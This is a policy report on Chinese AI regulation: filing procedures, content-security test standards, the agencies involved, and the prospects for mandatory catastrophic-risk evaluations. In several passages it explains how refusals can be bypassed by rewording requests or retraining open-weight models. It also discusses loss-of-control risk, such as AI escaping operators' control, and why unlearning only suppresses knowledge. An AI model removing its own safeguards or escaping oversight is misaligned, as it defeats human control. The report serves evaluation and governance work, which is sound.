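# Prospects for binding catastrophic-risk evaluation requirements in Chinese AI regulation

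## What a binding catastrophic-risk test would be, and who makes AI rules in China

China requires developers to file and test a generative AI service before offering it to the public, and the testers mainly look for prohibited or harmful output. As of December 2026, no Chinese law, regulation or mandatory standard requires testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. The government has the legal means to impose such a requirement and has promised faster AI legislation, so one is plausible, but officials have not publicly committed to it. Whether it would clash with the government's plans for its AI industry would depend mostly on which models it covered.

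### Testing what a model can do

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm from AI. The harm could come from misuse, where somebody uses a model to mount a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer stop or correct. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the development of dangerous pathogens and the escape of AI systems from human control as examples. It notes that these are also called "frontier AI risks" because they are associated with the most advanced models.

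A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause catastrophic harm, even if it would normally refuse to. A content security test, which supports a service's filing in China, checks whether the model normally produces prohibited or harmful output.

Suppose a newspaper runs a crossword competition and worries that entrants will cheat with an AI model. It could ask the model for solutions a thousand times and count the refusals. It could also get past the refusals, by rewording the request or retraining the model a little, then give the model a dictionary and an afternoon to work and count the grids it completes. The same model might refuse every request in the first test and complete every grid in the second, after being retrained not to refuse. A model that agrees to help but gets most of the answers wrong would do badly on a count of refusals and pose no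 threat to the competition.

The gap matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. A company can filter a model's answers when it hosts the model on its own servers, but not when someone else runs a copy.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities pick a harm and choose tasks that represent its harder stages, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or finding a flaw in software. They give the model tools and repeated attempts to get its best performance, then compare that with a baseline, such as what a novice can do with only a search engine. Someone must also decide what score is too high. This procedure suits loss of control less well because that risk depends partly on what a system is inclined to do, as well as on what it can do, so evaluators usually try to test both.

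Chinese institutions already run both kinds of test. Singer and colleagues found that state-linked laboratories check for outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image and also examine whether models could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. A test's topic does not determine which kind it is. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, describes a benchmark on a testing platform called Fangsheng that apparently checked whether models make "appeals for rights". The benchmark may well reflect concern about AI escaping control, but it only checks what a model writes, so a model that is able to copy itself to another server could still pass.

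### What would count as a binding requirement

A binding requirement is a duty in law, regulation or mandatory standard, with a penalty or a refused release for those who do not meet it. For a Chinese rule to amount to a binding catastrophic-risk test, it would have to meet four conditions:

1. It names catastrophic risks. A general duty to keep AI "secure" is too loose, since a developer could discharge it with a content security test.
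2. It defines which models it covers, by size, computing power used in training, number of users or measured ability, and it settles whether open-weight releases count.
3. It specifies a test, or at least a standard of evidence that a regulator could check.
4. Failure has a consequence, such as a fine, a blocked release or an order to withdraw the model.

Several existing documents meet some, but not all, of these criteria. In a February 2024 document, TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, told providers of generative AI to pay close attention to long-term risks, including self-replication and misuse for biological or chemical weapons. As Ng pointed out in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, the document did not include concrete testing requirements for these risks.

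The draft export controls of October 2026 are almost the opposite. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies to the list of banned or restricted exports, and companies would have to register before exporting any of them. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the rules target data, sensitive uses and computing power. The draft therefore has a list of covered technologies and a real consequence, but the announced triggers do not include the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

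Companies also set their own rules. DeepSeek, the Beijing developer whose open-weight models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for hosted services and open-weight releases, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported. The policy creates no legal duty. DeepSeek wrote it, grants the approvals and can change both.

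Ng noted that two expert drafts of a national AI law, both in circulation by 2024, set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and listed exemptions for open-source AI. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, so a broad exemption could exclude many of the models that a catastrophic-risk test is meant to cover.

These conditions apply to published rules, but the Chinese state does not always need a published rule to act. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the government can certainly stop companies from releasing model weights, "whether through legal or other means". An official could call a company and ask it to hold back a model. That might work, but outsiders would rarely learn of the request, other developers could not plan around it, and it would create no lasting duty to test later models.

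### The ladder of Chinese norms

China has no comprehensive AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* says the rules are spread across specific laws, regulations and mandatory national standards. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators add a targeted rule for each new technology or use and rely on existing cybersecurity and data laws for their legal basis. A catastrophic-risk test could therefore appear at any of several levels, and its legal force would depend on the level. The table lists these levels from weakest to strongest.

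| Norm | Who issues it | What force it has | An example that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | None by itself | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration; committees such as TC260 write the drafts | Voluntary, unless a binding rule or a contract refers to it | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025) |
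| Mandatory standard (GB) | Ministries organise the drafting; the State Council approves the standard or authorises its approval | Nobody may supply products or services that fall short of it | Labelling of AI-generated content (GB 45438-2025) |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC, alone or jointly | Binding nationwide, with limited penalties | Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) |
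| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binding nationwide; can create licences and heavier penalties | Regulation on Network Data Security Management |
| Statute | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Overrides everything else in this table | Cybersecurity Law |

Mandatory standards have no place of their own in the formal hierarchy of legislation, but they draw legal force from a statute, the Standardization Law. They are the natural place to set out a test method because they can specify tasks, sample sizes and pass marks, which legislators would never put in a statute. The labelling standard shows that regulators are willing to use mandatory standards for AI.

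A departmental rule is quicker to make than a State Council regulation, but it is weaker in two ways that matter for a release test. First, a 2021 State Council notice caps the fines a ministry can create without a higher law behind them at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or 200,000 yuan where the violation harms life and health or financial security. Either amount is negligible for a company training frontier models. Second, the Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new licences by their own rules, so a formal power to refuse release until a model passes would need a statute or an act of the State Council. This limit may constrain the CAC less than the law's wording suggests, because the existing filing system already works much like a licence.

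A document with low legal rank can also bind developers if a higher-ranking rule refers to it. Ng explained in 2024 that binding regulations required developers to submit safety self-assessments, and that the content of those assessments largely followed TC260's technical document, which had no binding force of its own. Ng suggested that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could plausibly ask developers to cover them in the same self-assessment. This is probably the shortest route to a binding test, since developers already submit these assessments to a regulator. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an opinion piece, goes further and argues that the government already has the tools to make companies adopt published safety policies. The argument is sound about the government's legal powers, but it is not evidence that officials intend to use them.

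Documents sometimes lose content as they move up the regulatory hierarchy. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that when TC260 began turning its technical document into a national standard, the first draft left out the long-term risks. In 2025, *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards still concentrated on current harms. At the top of the hierarchy, legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law, but *AI Safety in China #23* noted that it gave developers no new binding duties.

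### The agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services and runs the filing systems. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC promotes industry less than the ministries described below, but it also considers growth. For example, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under CAC guidance, makes promoting AI innovation and development the first priority.

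TC260 writes most Chinese AI security standards as well as the frameworks. It formally belongs to the national standards administration, but the Carnegie Endowment places it under the CAC, which is more useful for understanding who steers it. In 2026 it set up an AI safety working group, which may signal faster work on national standards, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry. At a press conference in August 2026, its officials said China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, described AI's spread through manufacturing and mentioned that several cities were trying out AI ethics reviews (Yan [闫], 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

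The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and test body under MIIT, has evaluated AI products since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part in its Fangsheng tests partly because a good score helps sell a product. In 2026 CAICT widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings together companies and universities. Leading developers made voluntary safety commitments through the AIIA in December 2024, but the alliance can only embarrass members that break them, since it has no power to issue fines.

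The Ministry of Science and Technology, too, both promotes and regulates AI. It funds research, and its regulatory work includes rules on ethics review and its share of the draft export controls.

So does the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates economic plans and large investments. In July 2026 its spokesperson promised support for model research, new sites for piloting AI applications and faster work on an AI law in a single statement, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. In November another commission official promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The commission has no power to pass a law, though it can put one on the agenda.

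The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it was a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, that mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. As of mid-2025, it did not test models itself or impose requirements on developers. Some of its members do run evaluations, including CAICT and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

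The CAC therefore has the power to hold back a public service, but much of the state's experience in testing for frontier risks is in a body under MIIT. A working catastrophic-risk test would probably need both. There is precedent for a joint rule, since seven agencies, including MIIT, the science ministry and the planning commission, issued the 2023 measures on generative AI together.

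## Binding regulations: what developers must file and assess before release

The most direct way to introduce a binding test is probably to build on the assessments that developers already submit, so this section follows one product through the existing process.

### Registering the algorithm

A Guangzhou company training a chatbot to answer gardeners' questions needs no approval from the CAC to collect data or train the model. Its filing duties begin when it offers the chatbot to the public, including in an open beta. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a compliance guide that a group of Chinese practitioners compiled at the end of 2025, lists the belief that beta tests are exempt as a common mistake among companies.

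The filing rules cover services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". According to the guide, this may include any service that offers the public information or interaction, not only social networks, so the gardening company should assume that its service is covered.

The first obligation is algorithm filing, which means registering the algorithm's operator, purpose and self-assessment with the CAC. The CAC and three other agencies created this system in 2022, mainly for algorithms that rank news feeds and search results, but their definition also covered algorithms that generate content. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) requires a provider to submit its details within ten working days of launch. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue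 a filing number, and the only ground for refusal in the text is incomplete documents.

Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed commitment, a description of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment and a summary for publication. The process is closer to registration than inspection, because the provider may launch first and the agencies can issue a filing number without judging the algorithm safe. They can also assess the algorithm separately and order corrections.

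In 2023 a second set of provisions extended the system to "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Filing now also applies to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology behind somebody else's service, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026).

In the English text hosted by the legal archive AGORA, Article 15 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires providers and technical supporters to assess the security of certain tools, including those that generate "special items, scenarios, or other non-biometric information" that might involve national security. No other regulation comes as close to requiring a test of a model rather than a service. But the same article covers the editing of faces and voices,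 and the provisions are mostly about deepfakes and false information, so applying Article 15 to pathogen design would stretch its meaning considerably.

### The review before launch

The gardening company's harder task is the generative AI filing, a separate review that a public generative AI service must pass before launch. Its legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17, a single sentence, requires providers to "carry out security assessments in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to complete the algorithm filing described above, but it does not mention a separate generative AI filing.

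The CAC developed the second filing in practice. The newsletter ChinaTalk interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, and they often complained that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing.

This history is a better guide to the prospects for a catastrophic-risk test than the wording of the measures. Without amending the measures, officials turned a general duty to assess security into a review with its own forms, tests and refusals. They could add questions about biological weapons in the same way, as Ng suggested, and later drop them without telling anybody. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether companies had ever answered them.

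In Guangdong, the province that includes Guangzhou, the process starts with a preliminary test. According to the compliance guide, the company sends two or three people from its product, compliance and algorithm teams, and receives the application documents only once the chatbot passes. It then prepares:

- an application form and a security assessment report
- the user agreement and privacy policy
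- the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data
- a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, covering 17 kinds of risk
- a set of test questions
- 20 test accounts, ten of them with no content filter

The security assessment follows a national standard, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that concentrates on training data and outputs. On the application form, the company must state what the service does, who will use it, what data went into the model and what computing resources it needs to run the service. The form, as the guide describes it, does not require the company to report how much computing power it used for training. Western laws on frontier AI commonly use that figure to identify the most advanced models, so a Chinese rule with a similar threshold would require adding a question to the form.

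The unfiltered accounts are more promising because they let testers see what the model produces before the company's filters remove anything, which an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would also need. However, a chat account would not normally let the evaluator retrain the model or connect it to tools.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the chatbot. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC. There, experts review the material, officials run another technical test, and the CAC consults the industry ministry and the police. A company that fails at the provincial stage can fix the problem and resubmit. One that fails at the national stage has to restart the filing, according to Guangzhou's guide.

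MIIT can draw on CAICT's testers, so it could raise a concern about a model's capabilities at this stage without a change in the law. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

The compliance guide estimates that preparation takes about five months, including time to train and adjust the model. The review takes another two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, with large variation between cases. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the city's average had fallen to two months after they began guiding applicants one by one.

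The gardening company could avoid most of this by calling someone else's model that has already completed the filing, without modifying it. It would then only have to register with the provincial office and would not need to submit a security assessment report. If it fine-tuned the model on gardening manuals, it would have to go through the full filing.

### What the numbers reveal

The number of services that pass is growing fast. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

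| Date | Services that completed the generative AI filing | Applications registered on top of a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October 2026 the CAC approved 133 services, or about three per working day. (It does not announce refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.) At that pace, reviewers can check documents and run a set of standard questions. They could not give every applicant a serious dangerous-capability evaluation, which may need specialists and weeks of work, and a gardening chatbot built on a small model would not warrant one. A catastrophic-risk test would therefore need a rule for selecting the few models that do. The filing system has no such rule, and sorts services by whether they reach the public and whether they run on a model that has already passed.

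The system also does not reliably track changes to models. ChinaTalk found that the registry lists model families and seldom individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry. Providers are supposed to report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but in those two months of 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one service. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so evidently either most updates do not count as changes or companies do not report them.

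Testing only at the first launch may be tolerable for content security, since a company can carry its filters over from one version to the next. It is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because a new version may be able to do something dangerous that the version on file could not, and the original test would miss it.

### Launching without a filing

If the gardening company launches without the algorithm filing, regulators first warn it and set a deadline. If it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The Interim Measures add no fine of their own and instead refer to the penalties in statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and finally suspend the service.

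Suspension and removal are the main means of enforcement. App stores must check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its assessment and filing, and must refuse or remove any service that breaks the rules. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT, telling developers they lacked the necessary licences (Xie and Zhao, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*).

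The compliance guide describes several enforcement cases from 2025. A face-swapping app from Zhejiang was removed from app stores because its operator had skipped the security assessment. In Jiangsu, officials found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without a filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to complete one. Shanghai's regulator took 54 apps offline. It also opened penalty cases against three websites that had restored AI functions after being ordered to remove them, the first time it had used the Interim Measures in this way.

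The scale has since grown. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The product count is more than six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. Not all of the products broke the filing rules, but the comparison suggests that a lot of AI reaches the Chinese public outside the filing and registration system, at least for a while.

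Local governments also reward companies for filing. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area pays a company one million yuan for a newly approved model, ten times the maximum fine for failing to file an algorithm. Districts in Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and many other cities offer similar payments, and Beijing's Shijingshan district gives developers with approved models up to ten million yuan towards computing costs. These payments give companies a reason to file even if they doubt they would be caught for not filing.

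These cases show that Chinese regulators will remove AI products in large numbers, but they are weaker evidence of how regulators would enforce a catastrophic-risk test. None of the published cases was based on a model's capabilities. An inspector can find an unfiled app by searching an app store, but would need the developer's records or access to the model to tell whether the developer had tested it properly, or at all, for help with nerve agents. Article 19 of the Interim Measures offers a starting point, since it requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give inspectors technical support.

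### What the rules leave out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in China and use it for its own research without filing anything. The exemption makes sense for a regulator worried about what the public reads, since the public never sees the output. But even before the model had outside users, it could escape its operators' control, an employee could misuse it, or a thief could copy it.

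The Interim Measures also do not cover Chinese companies that serve only customers abroad, and ChinaTalk lists overseas operations and military research among the uses the registry misses. Somebody planning a biological attack from another country could use such a company's service, and the victims might well include people in China.

Open-weight models are the most important omission for catastrophic misuse. The Interim Measures do not mention them. They regulate "services", and a downloadable model does not provide a service until someone runs it. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, interpreted the rules the same way in a *Science* article summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*. They described the exemptions for research and open-source models as part of what makes Chinese regulation friendly to innovation, but acknowledged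 that misuse of open-source models could pose "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with frontier models.

The exemption has limits. A developer that publishes weights for use in other companies' products is arguably a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions and would then have to file its algorithm, though the government would not test the model before the upload. A company that builds a public service in China on downloaded weights must file that service in the usual way, and the compliance guide warns against building on foreign open-source models that have not been filed.

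The state checks services built on a model, but not the model itself. This is enough to control what most Chinese users see, but it does little to stop an attacker who runs a modified copy in private. Under the present rules, a gardening chatbot goes through two rounds of government testing, while a far more capable model can be released for download without any government testing.

### The rules added in 2026

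Several newer instruments have come into force since January 2026. The highest in rank is Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, which addresses AI but left developers' duties unchanged. It appears in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity and provides that the state will back AI research, supply data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. A ministry drafting a testing rule could cite the phrase on risk monitoring and assessment as its authority, but that phrase does not yet commit the government to anything specific.

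The rules on human-like AI companions are much more concrete. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, under four months after publishing a draft, and they took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that they apply to services offering "continuous emotional interaction". Providers must intervene when a user appears to be at risk of suicide and obtain parental consent for children under 14. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) notes that providers must manage security from deployment to the end of the service.

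The agencies softened some of the draft's requirements but still produced a binding rule against a specific, serious harm within months. The Interim Measures had taken three months from draft to final text. Drafting time evidently does not stand in the way of a catastrophic-risk rule. The companion rules also work through the existing system, under which the CAC approved 133 services in September and October, including one companion.

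Their criteria for choosing which services to assess would not transfer well to catastrophic risks, though. The December 2025 draft required a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Those thresholds suit harms that grow with the number of users, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even with ten users if one of them intends to cause harm.

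The AI ethics review measures, which MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026, cover the research stage, which the Interim Measures exempt. Universities, research institutes and companies must either set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed or pay an outside service centre to do it. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both reviews.

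China's 2023 general science-ethics rules indicate which AI projects count as high-risk. They list human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake. The last category could be read broadly enough to cover loss of control, but the list does not include weapons.

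An ethics committee could ask for a dangerous-capability evaluation before approving a training run, and no other Chinese regulator or reviewer regularly has a say that early. But the committee will often consist of the developer's own staff, and the measures' main requirements don't oblige it to ask. Whether committees ask will depend largely on the supporting standards. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT plans to help write these, including one on assessing ethics risks, and may open a review centre of its own. Since CAICT also runs a benchmark for frontier risks, it would be well placed to add frontier-risk tests to ethics reviews.

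In May 2026 the government issued opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code with little supervision. Opinions set policy, but a developer could not be fined just for ignoring them, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal rules can create penalties. Some secondary accounts overstate the opinions' force by calling them enforceable. Agencies may still follow them when writing standards or reviewing filings.

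Courts can add pressure after something has gone wrong. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion on AI favours fault-based liability, which generally requires a claimant to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. If dangerous-capability evaluations became normal industry practice, a judge might treat skipping one as carelessness. That gives developers some reason to test, but a weak one for catastrophic risks, because an attack that killed thousands would produce claims far beyond what most companies could pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does not grow in proportion to the harm.

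### The instruments against the four conditions

None of the instruments below meets the first of the four conditions for a binding test, which is to name catastrophic risks. The Interim Measures come closest to meeting the other three, with a defined scope, an established test and the power to refuse a launch. However, the scope excludes open-weight releases, and the test measures only content.

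| Instrument | Names catastrophic risks? | Defines what it covers? | Specifies a relevant test? | Consequence for failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions (2022) | No | Yes: public services able to influence opinion | No: self-assessment only | Yes: small fines, suspended updates |
| Deep synthesis provisions (2023) | No | Yes: services that generate or alter content, and their technical supporters | No: security assessments aimed at content | Yes: removal from app stores, suspension |
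| Interim Measures and generative AI filing (2023) | No | Yes: public services, with no threshold for capability | No: content security test | Yes: refused launch, suspension |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | No | No | No | No |
| Companion rules (2026) | No: suicide and harm to minors | Yes: continuous emotional interaction | No: duties to protect users | Yes: refused filing |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | No | Yes: AI projects, including research | No: committee review | Partly: a project needs approval, often from the developer's own committee |

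## Technical standards: what the required content security test measures

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not describe it. The details first came from TC260-003, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standard-setting, this technical document set the standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the measures. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025. The new standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), keeps the title and most of the numerical requirements.

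### The questions and the pass marks

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
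- two kinds of poor answer, grossly inaccurate or useless, that matter in sensitive services such as medical advice

To test its chatbot, the gardening company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might provoke such content. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others, and the company should update it every month. The company then draws 1,000 questions at random, and people mark the chatbot's answers. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. In a second check, software marks the answers to 1,000 questions.

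Two smaller question banks test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer on subjects that a cautious developer might block altogether, such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A model therefore can't pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
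|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, marked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, marked by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
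| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The company must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and must exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must repeat the check after collecting the data.

The national standard defines model output as what the model produces before any further processing, so a separate filter should not improve the score. The test therefore measures the model itself more directly than most of the filing process does. But refusals the developer has trained into the model still count in its favour.

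### Who writes the exam and who marks it

The company can run the test itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the test itself, TC260-003 requires the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side to sign the report. China Briefing, a business publication, reports that intermediaries charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a generative AI filing.

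A company that tests itself writes the questions, draws the sample and marks the answers. Officials can catch a dishonest result fairly easily, because they run their own tests during the filing and any educated reader can recognise most prohibited content. They would find it much harder to check a company's claim that its model cannot help make a pathogen.

Developers also helped write the standard, whose listed drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. This is normal in standard-setting and brings in expertise, but it also gives companies a chance to soften requirements. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that a companion standard on data annotation, the labelling of examples for training, cut the required share of safety examples from 30% in the draft to 3% in the final version. The final version does require at least 200 safety examples for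 each risk.

The numbers in GB/T 45654-2025 have a weaker legal status than their precision suggests. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is only recommended, although *AI Safety in China #21* reports that companies have to treat it as a requirement when they file. CSET, the research centre that translated the standard, doubts how far officials can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

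### What a thousand questions can show

If the gardening company samples exactly 1,000 questions, its chatbot needs 900 acceptable answers and may fail up to 100 times. The pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern the promotion of terrorism, about 25 of them will be in the sample. The chatbot could fail all of those and still pass, as long as it failed no more than about 75 of the other questions.

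Now suppose all 1,000 answers are acceptable. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of questions gives approximately this limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million questions without a failure.

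Even the 0.3% figure is reliable only if the test questions resemble what users will ask. Someone trying to misuse the chatbot will search for wording that gets past its refusals, and randomly drawing questions from the company's own bank doesn't imitate that search.

For offensive text, a failure rate of 0.3% may well be good enough. A service that receives 100,000 provocative questions a day would produce up to 300 bad answers a day, and most of these would each be seen by only one person. Users would complain about some of them, and the company could then block similar answers.

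Rare, severe harm is different because a few successes can matter a great deal. An attacker who gets a usable answer 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of getting at least one in 1,000 attempts. One usable answer is not enough to carry out an attack, which takes many steps and requires the attacker to recognise which answers are right. But a test that allows for 100 failures was plainly not designed with such an attacker in mind.

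A bigger sample would solve only part of the problem, because a dangerous-capability evaluation measures the best a model can do. An evaluator might treat five successes in a hundred attempts at one difficult task as a serious warning, whereas a model with 95 acceptable results out of 100 would comfortably pass the content security test.

### Refusals that users can remove

A refusal rate of 95% describes a model as its developer released it, so it gives almost no information about an open-weight model that somebody has retrained to stop refusing.

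Removing the dangerous knowledge itself would be a stronger protection, but it is hard. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a preprint from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University, found that many methods for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge only suppress it, and that the knowledge can return after a little retraining (summarised in *AI Safety in China #21*).

Other Chinese researchers report progress on defences. *AI Safety in China #23* describes a method from the South China University of Technology that trains a model to answer dangerous requests with harmless but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee when the user asks about a bomb. If an attacker retrains the model to comply, the model also loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. A team from Peking University and Tsinghua University says its method erases information so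 that retraining cannot restore it.

If such defences hold up, a regulator could require them for open-weight releases. The tester would then have to attack the model by retraining it and measure what it could do afterwards, which GB/T 45654-2025 does not include.

The standard has a new section on models that run on a user's own device. Providers must activate the service through official channels, install a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send out security updates. *AI Safety in China #21* suggests that these rules may become relevant to some open-source models that organisations run on their own equipment, but says it is unclear how anyone could enforce them. The rules might work for a phone maker that controls the software on its phones, but they would not stop someone from downloading the weights and leaving out the filter.

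### What became of the long-term risks

The national standard drops TC260-003's warning about long-term risks, which covered deception, malware, self-replication and weapons. The standard's entries closest to catastrophic risk are "endangering national security", harm to another person's health and the promotion of terrorism. A company could include questions about nerve agents under one of these entries, but the standard does not require it to.

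Removing the warning had little practical effect because no test was attached to it, but officials lost a text they could cite when asking a developer about these risks. TC260 has not publicly explained the removal. One innocent explanation is that drafters of a national standard prefer testable requirements, and an instruction to "pay close attention" is hard to test. TC260 now covers long-term risks in its AI Safety Governance Frameworks instead.

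In September 2025 TC260 also published its *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and rank them by the importance of the service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. *AI Safety in China #23* reports four levels of severity. The highest includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the second-highest includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

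The guidelines tell companies to form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, report significant incidents to regulators and, if necessary, suspend the service or retrain the model. The only dangerous misuse they mention is a model sharing hacking or data-theft techniques. They don't cover biological or chemical weapons or loss of control. Even so, the reporting channel could help with catastrophic risks, since regulators would want to hear quickly about a near miss. Reporting and suspension are much less useful for open-weight models, because a developer may never learn how people use its model and cannot suspend copies that users have already downloaded.

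### What a dangerous-capability evaluation could borrow

The question banks could serve as a first screen. A model that cannot answer undergraduate questions about virology is unlikely to help a novice make a virus, so a regulator could exempt it from further testing. Evaluators would first have to disable or bypass refusals, because otherwise they could not distinguish a model that withholds the answers from one that lacks the knowledge. They would also need a separate threshold for each danger instead of a pooled 90%.

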